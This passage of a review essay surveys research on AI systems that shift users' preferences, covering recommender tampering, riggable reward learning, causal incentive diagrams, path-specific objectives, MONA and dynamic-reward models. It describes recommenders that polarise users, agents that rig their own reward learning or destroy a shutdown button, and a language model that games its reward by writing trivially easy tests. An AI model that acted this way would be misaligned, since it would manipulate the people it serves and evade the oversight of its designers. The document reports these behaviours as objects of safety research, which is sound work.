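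They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They trained the network on 7,500 of 10,000 ten-step histories. It predicted preferences about as well as an exact calculation based on full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. It also predicted, with fair accuracy, how a whole population would drift under a random recommender. That was a fairly easy test, because in half of the histories the recommender already behaved like the random one 80% of the time.

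Someone has to supply the choice model, and nobody knows the right one for real people. Predictions stayed accurate when the researchers made the model moderately wrong and got worse when they made it more wrong. Supplying a choice model still assumes less than earlier work did, including the news site of Krueger and colleagues, where the researchers fully specified how preferences change.

Kasirzadeh and Evans give an example of why inferring preferences is hard. Two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but they will probably respond differently to an article about national politics. A model that learns from clicks would make the same prediction for both students until their behaviour diverged.

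### Safe shifts

Forecasting how preferences will change does not determine whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues proposed listing some paths of preference change that people have reason to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treating large departures from them as suspect. They did not try to define a good change. The approach is deliberately cautious, so it will flag some harmless changes.

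They used two safe shifts. In the first, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start, which they call a very crude standard. The second is the natural preference shift under a random recommender. They would have liked to know how preferences would develop in a person who could take in all the available content and fully control the process. No such person exists, so they settled for a random feed, which at least does not steer anyone. A user may want to change in ways that neither standard allows for.

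To measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift, the method takes the items a user actually chose and scores them twice, once by the preferences the user now has and once by the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift:

D = Σ E[ xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ ].

D is large if the user has come to love things they would otherwise have disliked, and small if their preferences have changed but they would have enjoyed the same items anyway.

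In the experiments, preferences and items are points on a circle, and an item's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the user's preferences. Suppose a user starts at 130° and would naturally drift to 80°, but a recommender moves them to 270° and shows them items there. Each item scores 1 by the user's present preferences, −0.77 by their original preferences, and −0.98 by the preferences they would have developed naturally. If the user had instead ended up at 105° and been shown items there, each item would score 1 by their present preferences and 0.91 by each of the other two.

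The penalised objective uses all three scores. Let r be the engagement by present preferences, r₀ by initial preferences and rₙ by natural ones. Subtracting a penalty for each departure gives

r − ν₁(r − r₀) − ν₂(r − rₙ),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. If both are 1/3, this comes to one third of r + r₀ + rₙ. Carroll and colleagues gave the three scores equal weight in training, so the recommender was in effect maximising their sum. It could still gain by changing users, but only if the items it led them to would also suit the people they had been or would have become.

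### What the penalty did

The simulated users follow a model that Carroll and colleagues adapted from economics, in which people partly choose their preferences for convenience. Users expect future lists to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to move towards preferences that such lists would satisfy. Their preferences all start near 130°. The researchers also made users' choices less random around 80° and much less random around 270°. A recommender gets more engagement from users whose choices are less random, so it can increase engagement by moving users to 270°.

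For the main comparison, the researchers trained recommenders directly on these users, as if a company could experiment freely on the public. They call this oracle training. The table gives the average total over a user's history, with the sums as published.

| Recommender | Engagement by present preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
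| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It did so by driving users into one small region of the circle, where the items they chose scored negatively under the preferences they would naturally have had. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly.

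The penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Penalised training maximises that sum, so the increase shows that the training worked but is little evidence of whether users were better off. The drop in engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below the level of the ordinary myopic recommender. A drop of that size would matter to a company that earns its money from engagement.

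A real company would not want to train an unproven recommender on the public, so the researchers repeated the long-horizon training on the neural network's simulated clicks. They then tested the resulting recommenders on the simulated users themselves. The sum was 15.52 and engagement was 5.48 with the penalty, compared with 3.36 and 6.40 without it. The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender learned from the network's imperfect model of users.

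The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It ranked them correctly, but it estimated the sum of the unpenalised one at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. It also estimated that the long-horizon recommender trained on the users themselves without a penalty would score 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. A company could have used these estimates to choose correctly the less manipulative of two recommenders here, but a regulator checking whether a single recommender stayed within a fixed limit might have approved one that did not.

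### Simulated users and real ones

Both groups built the shift into their simulations. Krueger and colleagues say they designed their simulated news site so that auto-induced distributional shift (ADS) would happen, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a recommender trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiments therefore give no evidence about whether, or how much, real people's preferences shift in these ways.

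The simulations give evidence about learning algorithms. On the news site, the users followed the same rules whether or not the researchers added PBT, so PBT must account for the extra change. In the experiments by Carroll and colleagues, the unpenalised recommenders faced the same kind of users and differed only in how much weight their training gave to later rewards. If changing people can increase a recommender's reward, these results show that some ordinary training methods will find ways to do it and others mostly will not. This would have been hard to learn from a real platform, where nobody can look up a user's true preferences or run the same year twice.

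Other researchers face the same trade-off. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that simulations let researchers explore what would have happened otherwise, but rest on assumptions that may not hold outside them. Experiments on live platforms involve real behaviour, but platform policies restrict them and they usually cover only short periods. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) proves what a learner's data will tend towards when the learner keeps altering that data, and supports the theory with experiments on two synthetic data sets. But such a theorem doesn't show how changeable people are.

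One newer approach simulates users with language models instead of hand-written rules. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users browsed a site that recommended only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate action and horror films higher and generally rated very different kinds of films lower. This happened without a hand-written rule that exposure increases liking, but psychologists have long described that effect in people, and the language model may be reproducing descriptions of it from its training data. The paper calls for further validation on other data.

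*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reviews a live video recommender that engineers trained by reinforcement learning, on the premise that recommendations change users over time. One of their changes increased watch time by 0.85%. The engineers did not isolate the effect of recommendations on users' later preferences, so the gain may have come only from choosing better videos. A platform can therefore benefit from the kind of training that worried Carroll and colleagues without anyone knowing whether it has changed what people want.

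The lack of real users weakens these papers as warnings about existing platforms, but it does not support the claim that researchers never worked on the problem. Krueger and colleagues stated the incentive precisely enough to test for it, found training methods that reveal it, and reported that their own remedy failed on the news site. Carroll and colleagues modified a recommender's objective to penalize changing people's preferences, and ICML published the work. A critic can still argue that the penalty does not remove the incentive, because the recommender still gains from changing its users whenever the extra engagement outweighs the penalty.

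## The reply from designs that remove the incentive to influence

Other researchers have tried to design systems that gain nothing from changing people's preferences, rather than penalising such changes. These designs exclude from a system's score whatever it achieves by altering what people want. They do not require an account of which preferences are good.

### Learning a reward function without steering it

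*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn what people want while already acting on it. Such a system can steer its own learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. The paper appeared at IJCAI, a leading AI conference.

In the running example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine and asks one parent which to pursue. Either parent will give a definite answer, which the child will accept and which fixes the child's reward function. The banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1, because the example assumes that success comes more easily in banking. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the parents would say.

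| What the child knows about the parents | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to favour either career, independently of the other | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
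| The mother favours banking and the father medicine | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes the reward function it can expect to end up with. Suppose a child will pursue whichever career a parent recommends, knows that the parents disagree, and expects more reward from following the mother's answer. The child can then determine the career by choosing to ask her. Similarly, suppose Alice wants to eat well in the morning but wants fast food late at night. An AI assistant that knows this could determine which instructions she gives by choosing when to ask.

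When the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the family, and the child can discover it but not alter it. Learning of this kind is uninfluenceable. Formally, let h be the full history of what the agent did and observed, and let μ stand for a possible environment, which here means a pair of parents with particular opinions. The learning process is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) assigns reward functions to environments in such a way that

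P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The agent's actions affect only P(μ | h), its evidence about which environment it is in, and not which reward function belongs to that environment.

Parents with independent opinions are an intermediate case. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the child cannot change the expected result by choosing whom to ask, and Armstrong and colleagues call the process unriggable. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career it learns is right. No fact about the family determines which career is right, so the process is still influenceable.

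That gap can matter a great deal. For example, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black. There is a reward function for each side, which gives a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent is rewarded when its opponent wins, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The agent therefore makes the swap, which reverses what its designers wanted.

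Riggable learning can lead an agent to do worse by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child knows that the mother favours banking and the father medicine, and that asking the mother reduces the reward by 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking him. Yet asking the father would have been better by both reward functions, with 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that for any riggable process some relabelling of the reward functions would produce one.

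They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by applying the same baseline idea to what the system learns. If someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour, the agent can write its own and put it in. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, writing its own achieves nothing, because that is no evidence about what people would otherwise have written.

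The remedy was tested in a small grid where an agent can walk to either parent, to a pile of money worth 10 to a banker, or to a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent treats the career the mother would name if it went straight to her as correct, whether or not it goes. The ordinary agent uses the first answer it receives, and splits its reward evenly between the two careers if it never asks.

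| What the agent knows | Ordinary agent, by its own reckoning | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother favours banking, father medicine | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both favour medicine | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent opinions | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents favour medicine, the ordinary agent avoids them. Until it asks, half its reward still comes from banking, so it takes the money. When the parents' opinions are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer. When it already knows that the mother favours banking, it walks over to hear her say so before collecting the money, and loses 0.4 on the detour.

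An uninfluenceable process can still learn the wrong thing. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, over a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour. That includes the chess player that swaps its reward functions. Uninfluenceability guarantees that the agent cannot alter the facts it learns from, but the designers still have to pick the right facts. They also have to pick them early, because a learning process that people can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to correct a system after switching it on.

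### Reading incentives off a diagram

The 2020 paper compares learning processes with diagrams showing which variables affect which others. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), published at the main AAAI conference, turned such diagrams into a general test for whether a system has an incentive to influence a particular variable.

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the system's choices, utility nodes for its rewards, and the remaining nodes for other relevant factors, such as a user's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and the arrows never form a loop.

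A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it earns part of its utility by way of its effect on X. To check this, take the system's best policy and imagine that X alone behaves as though the system had made some other decision d, while everything else stays the same. There is an incentive if, for every optimal policy, this changes the expected utility for some d:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U].

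In the earlier example, the user clicks on type A videos half the time, and on type B videos with probability 0.3 at first but 0.8 after seeing one. Over two videos, the best plan is to show B twice, for 1.1 expected clicks. If the user's taste had stayed as it would be after two A videos, showing B twice would have brought only 0.6 expected clicks. The recommender gets the other 0.5 by changing the user's taste, so it has an instrumental control incentive on that taste.

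Everitt and colleagues prove that a simple graphical test detects where such incentives can arise. In a given diagram, some choice of numbers creates an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

Their definition replaced an older one, from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), which was based only on whether a system would benefit from controlling a variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that, under the older definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no means of doing so. The newer definition excludes such cases by requiring a path from the decision to the variable. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent's intention to cause an outcome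 in terms of why the agent chose its policy, and finds that intention requires the same kind of path.

In the diagram of a recommender that maximises clicks, one path runs from the posts it shows to the user's later opinions and then to the clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest cutting the last part of this path. A separately trained model predicts how often a user with the original opinions would click, and the recommender is rewarded for these predicted clicks instead of the real ones. In the example with two videos, B would now be worth 0.3 each time it appeared and A 0.5, so the recommender would show A twice.

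The prediction has to describe the user as they were before the recommender influenced them. If engineers train the model on people who have already spent an hour with the recommender, its predictions will include the effects of that hour. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict clicks on each post as if the user saw no others. A commenter on a related post pointed out that, taken literally, this means learning from only one post per user, which would throw away most of a platform's data.

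The graphical test also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. It treats a path that could gain a recommender one extra click a year the same as a path that could double its revenue. Whoever applies the test must know which arrows belong in the diagram, though a system's designers often know this for the part they built.

### Path-specific objectives

Freezing a model of the user's opinions is one way to cut the causal path from a system's influence on those opinions to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues generalised the approach to systems that act over many steps, in settings where some things are safe to reward and others are not.

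"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the environment delicate if it is subtle and manipulable. Subtle means that it is hard to write a reward for. For example, people may not agree on how to rank political views, or it may be wrong for a company to impose a ranking. In other cases the law forbids the reward, as it might if a trading system were rewarded for moving a market price. Manipulable means that deliberate action can easily do harm. The paper's main example of delicate state is user preferences. In contrast, the bandwidth a video service uses is easy to price.

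A path-specific objective counts only the reward that an action earns by routes that avoid the delicate state. Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā some default action. An ordinary objective evaluates a with Z as it would develop after a. The path-specific objective evaluates

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where Z_ā is the course that the delicate state would have taken after the default action. The calculation also assumes a policy for the system's later actions. Since Z_ā is the same whatever the system does, no action can score better by changing Z.

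In a small example, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, and the person falls in the river | — |

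An ordinary agent barges the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total of 10. A penalty of 11 for barging would reduce that total to −1, but the example represents cases where nobody knows how to write the penalty. The person's position is the delicate state. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay on the short path whatever the agent does. Under that assumption, barging would not clear the way, so the agent takes the long path for a total of 1.

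The agent does not try to keep the person dry, however. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time. If it knocks the person into the river by accident, it takes the short path and collects the 10. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for the accidents. They consider this flexibility useful because an agent should respond to the world as it is. A recommender built this way would adapt when a user's tastes changed, whatever the reason, but would not plan to change them.

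Designers have to choose the default. The most principled option in the paper is a policy baseline, which simulates how the delicate state would develop under some trusted policy. A state baseline uses a rule of thumb for how the state usually changes, and the crudest option holds it fixed at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues warn that designers cannot determine the path-specific effect over more than one step from experiments alone, so they need further assumptions or a simulator.

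### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive makes people safer only if an indifferent system does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already live among many competing attempts to persuade them. But they say stability is hard to prove.

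The researchers tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, in which population-based training selects the most accurate recommenders. They treated readers' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the site as safe to influence, reasoning that a site may fairly win readers by serving them well. They then changed the score for selecting recommenders so that it measured accuracy against the interests readers would have had under one of the three baselines.

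Over 100 random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in readers' interests by a similar amount, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But the drift did not stop, and even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some, because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows readers the same topic, which shifts their interests faster. The news site is therefore an unstable environment by the paper's definition.

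The longer runs also changed the result for context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had proposed. It slowed learning at first, so it appeared to reduce drift. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and readers' interests ended up drifting more.

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) found a less obvious way for influence to persist under a design meant to remove the incentive for it. They imagine a mobile game in which an AI system chooses opponents for new players and earns money when players buy equipment, a practice they trace to a real patent. A beginner who loses to a strong opponent carrying an expensive weapon may conclude that the weapon was decisive and buy one. To prevent this, the designers score the system on what players would have bought if they had kept their original opinions of the weapons.

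This works if the choice is between a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive one that players use in the same way. It can fail if the flashy sword is replaced with a mace, because a player who loses to a mace both overrates maces and gains some skill in using them. No player in the system's data has gained the skill without the inflated opinion, so the data cannot show which of the two leads to the purchase. If the system's model attributes the purchase to skill, the corrected score still favours opponents with maces, and the system keeps manipulating players.

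The incentive researchers agreed that a system can still influence a variable it has no control incentive over. They had already renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to separate a system's goals from its side effects. Armstrong thought the problem went further, because such a system can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. The theorem remains true of the causal diagram, but a trained system acts on its own estimate of the causal links.

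### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans used causal influence diagrams to argue that remedies of this kind would not solve the problem for recommenders. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a user's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. Tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests. A trained recommender exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users.

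In their simulation of political content, a recommender makes 30 suggestions to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. This rule simplifies findings from research on real social media users.

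The trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political side. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, which the user rarely clicked on. It then switched to the user's own side for the second half and received the extra clicks. It did the same with partisan users who were not in its training. It recommended centrist articles to a centrist, because changing that user's opinions would not have increased clicks.

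The gain from tampering was small. A crude rule that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source achieved a similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because Q-learning settled on tampering every time they retrained it, even though policies that did not exploit tampering did nearly as well. The small gain also suggests that, at least in this simulation, a platform could give up tampering and lose little reward.

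Kasirzadeh and Evans object that most existing remedies address reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts its own record of a fixed target. A recommender leaves its reward function, a count of clicks, intact and changes the user, who is part of the environment and determines how the environment responds. They conclude that several remedies, including counterfactual ones, cannot transfer to recommenders. Those remedies assume that the hidden target has no direct effect on what the agent observes next, but a user's interests affect the next click, and a recommender learns from clicks.

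They accept that scoring a recommender on predicted clicks, as Everitt and colleagues proposed, avoids this difficulty. But it needs a detailed model of each user, and a frozen model goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics after an election, the recommender would keep withholding political articles because the old model predicts few clicks on them.

Path-specific objectives answer part of this. They allow the delicate state to affect everything else, including clicks, so they do not need the assumption that Kasirzadeh and Evans reject. A policy or state baseline can also let interests develop over time. In the political simulation, a recommender that counted clicks by the user's starting interests would lose 0.3 expected clicks each time it showed the strong left user a right-wing article and would never recover them, so it would have no incentive to polarise anyone. The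 objection about modelling users still stands, because setting the baseline requires a model of the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the work of Farquhar's group as a different set of strategies and do not claim to have refuted it. They thank Farquhar, Everitt and Carroll for comments.

### Where the idea came from

MIRI researchers were discussing the idea of ignoring one route to a goal well before the conference papers. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) divides MIRI's research plans into work on specifying the right objective and work on avoiding bad behaviour even when the objective is somewhat wrong. Removing an incentive belongs to the second kind.

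In the same year, Jessica Taylor proposed a rule in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, developing a suggestion by the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah. Her example again uses the shutdown button. If nobody presses the button, an AI system scores one point per paperclip. If somebody presses it, the system scores 10 points for having shut down at once and nothing for paperclips. Making ten paperclips causes people to press the button. The system can instead destroy the button and make nine, as an ordinary maximiser would.

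Under Taylor's rule, the system chooses its best action while treating the chance of a press as fixed, and that chance must match what the system's behaviour causes. Destroying the button can no longer be the best choice, because making ten paperclips scores at least as well whether or not the button is down, so the system leaves the button alone. But no single action satisfies the rule, so the system has to behave oddly, making ten paperclips half the time and shutting down unprompted the other half.

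Armstrong's alternative, in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016), cuts the link between action and button and gives the button a separate probability of going down. Three years later, a commenter showed that a system could exploit this by entering a lottery and pressing the button itself whenever it lost, so that it has won in every case where the button stays up. The mechanical arm example in MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility relies on the same flaw. Path-specific objectives avoid this problem by setting the button's position inside a causal model, which does not change who wins the lottery, instead of selecting the cases in which the button happens to be up.

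In their AAAI paper, Farquhar and colleagues list Taylor's post among the proposals that their framework generalises, along with uninfluenceable learning, frozen preference models and context swapping. They also cite Armstrong and Gorman's objection when they discuss the limits of their method. Both posts appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers.

On this problem, at least, publishable formal work and the critics' own work are hard to separate, because some of the same people did both. Armstrong had co-written the corrigibility paper with Soares and Yudkowsky, and he listed MIRI as one of his two affiliations on the 2020 paper. His three co-authors on that paper worked at DeepMind. MIRI helped fund the research, and the acknowledgements thank Taylor and Yudkowsky. A critic could answer that the central idea came from people under no pressure to publish,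 and that six years passed before a conference paper gave it a general form.

### From recommenders to language models

Researchers have since applied the graphical test to agents built on language models. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes early steps that make it easier to get a high reward later without doing what its designers wanted. One example would be an assistant that gradually made a user less critical to get better ratings the following week.

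MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to maximise only the reward of the current step. That reward combines the immediate result with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea. The overseer must judge each step without waiting to see how things turn out, because multi-step reward hacking could return when approval depended on outcomes.

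In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove, using the test from *Agent Incentives*, that an ordinary agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over the states and rewards of the current step. If a user's future preferences are among the later states, a MONA agent gains nothing by shaping them. It can still gain by misleading the overseer in the current step. They say that MONA cannot stop a chatbot from choosing a flattering answer that wins immediate approval, and that an incentive to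 manipulate the source of the approval remains. A company might also restore the incentive to influence later states by keeping whichever MONA agents had the best long-term results, much as population-based training did in the work of Krueger and colleagues.

A diagram of the training objective also cannot show what a particular language model will do in use. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, and proposes building incentives into the software that runs a personal assistant and measuring whether they change its behaviour. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) sets up office-like tasks that permit a shortcut, and compares versions where the shortcut helps with versions where it is useless. If a model takes the shortcut more often when it helps, the shortcut's usefulness must account for the difference.

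*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading language models on six tasks and found that their response to incentives varied by task. Incentives changed behaviour in bargaining and committee tasks, where they were part of how the task worked. In an inbox-sorting task, the stated incentive made no difference, as the researchers had predicted. This fits the causal picture, in which an incentive needs a route from the action to the score. But models also differed on the same task, which a diagram of the task would not have predicted.

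## A third view: the problem can be stated exactly but no objective solves it

Penalties and path-specific objectives both score a system by a chosen set of preferences, such as those a user had at the start or would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues (2024) ask whether any such choice is right once a system can change the person it serves. Of the eight choices they compare, some would reward a system for influence that people have good reason to object to, and the others are so cautious that they often leave the system nothing to do.

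This conclusion lies between the critics' charge and the two replies. It resembles the critics' view that the hard part of the problem is still unsolved, and it applies to remedies that Carroll and Farquhar had each published two years earlier. But the paper is itself formal work on that hard part, published at ICML. In the abstract on the conference website, Carroll and colleagues call the current approach to alignment "ill-posed" because it does not settle whether a system should serve a person's past, present or future self. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which Carroll co-wrote, also lists preference change as a challenge to aligning AI with human preferences.

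### A model in which the person can change

An assistance game has a single θ that never changes. The 2024 paper introduces the Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, in which θ can change at every step. A DR-MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a set Θ of possible values of θ. Its transition probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) describe how an action changes the person as well as the world. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

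Carroll and colleagues call θ the person's cognitive state, which includes anything about the person that affects how they would judge the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The definition is broad because current methods of learning from feedback cannot separate these things. Such a method might infer from people's clicks that they like clickbait, or from a beginner's chess moves that the beginner is trying to lose. They leave open which changes in θ count as real changes of preference. For example, someone who turns down breakfast because they have just eaten has probably not changed their preferences in any important sense.

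An ordinary MDP could include the person's tastes in the state and let the reward depend on them. This usually means scoring each step by the tastes the person has at that step. But people also have views about what should happen to them when they think differently. Someone may not want to be deceived next year, even if they would be happy at the time. A DR-MDP can represent this because it records how every action scores under every θ, including actions that happen while the person has a different θ.

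In the paper's main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, Bob returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| Whose judgement | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
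| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The best policy under the first row is never to show Bob conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while the best policy under the second row is always to show them, even if he has lost interest. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach, as here.

The designer then has to choose an objective U(ξ), which scores a whole trajectory ξ, the record of what happened and how the person changed. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such choice turns the DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP, by storing the full history in the state and giving U(ξ) as the reward at the end. Standard methods can therefore optimize any objective the designer chooses, but they do not help the designer choose one.

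### When converting Bob pays

An obvious choice is to score each step by the person's θ at that step:

U(ξ) = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The paper calls this real-time reward. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement maximises roughly this quantity, because each click reflects what the user likes at that moment.

The first time the system shows Bob conspiracy theories, he is still in his natural state and scores this at −100. He scores every later showing at 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist.

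| Horizon | Total from doing nothing | Total from always showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the system does best by leaving Bob alone. From three steps on, it does best by converting him, and each further step adds 90 to the advantage. A much stronger objection from Bob would only raise the number of steps required. If he scored the first showing at −10,000, converting him would still be best at any horizon of 113 steps or more.

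Bob's conversion is hypothetical, but *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which conversations with a language model had a similar effect on real people.

In symbols, with π_noop for the inaction policy and ξ^θ for the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through, an objective creates an incentive for reward influence if

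P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

for every policy π that is optimal by that objective. At a horizon of three, the only optimal policy is to show Bob conspiracy theories at every step, so real-time reward creates such an incentive.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call Theorem 1. It covers a finite DR-MDP with two cognitive states and no chance events, in which a particular action moves the person permanently from θ₀ to θ₁. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from s and θ. Let s₁ be the state just after the influence. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

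r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person and ε is a positive number. Then real-time reward creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. In other words, if life after the influence pays more on average than life without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will do best by influencing the person.

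The proof relies on the fact that reaching the right moment and changing the person takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of reward. After that, the system gains more than ε per step on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds this loss. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, who recovers as soon as the system stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

Its condition compares two lives by different standards, because the influenced person scores the life after the influence. A system can therefore meet the condition by making the person easier to please.

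A defender of real-time reward could accept this and say that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up a person's scores over time and compare the scores of different selves, and philosophers dispute both. The natural Bob could have tried to protect himself from conversion by reporting a larger objection for longer horizons, but the conspiracy theorist could raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

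A second example makes real-time reward look worse. Here, influence puts the person in a state where they score everything more highly.

| Whose judgement | System does nothing | System influences the person |
|---|---|---|
| Before influence | 5 | 0 |
| After influence | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer that the system do nothing, by 5 points. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximizing the real-time objective therefore goes against a preference that the person holds both before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a judgement on which both selves agree, though someone could argue that it should move people into states where they feel better about everything.

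### Why initial preferences do not solve it

If the trouble comes from scoring later steps by changed preferences, an obvious remedy is to ignore the changes. Initial reward scores every step by the θ the person started with:

U(ξ) = Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

If Bob starts in his natural state, this works, and the system leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, it would draw him back in, against his wishes at the time. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking Bob about his preferences again every month might not help, because as long as the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

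Lock-in could also affect a therapy chatbot. Suppose a client called Charlie initially approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. If the chatbot's makers learn his preferences at that point and train it to satisfy them over long conversations, it will tend to encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

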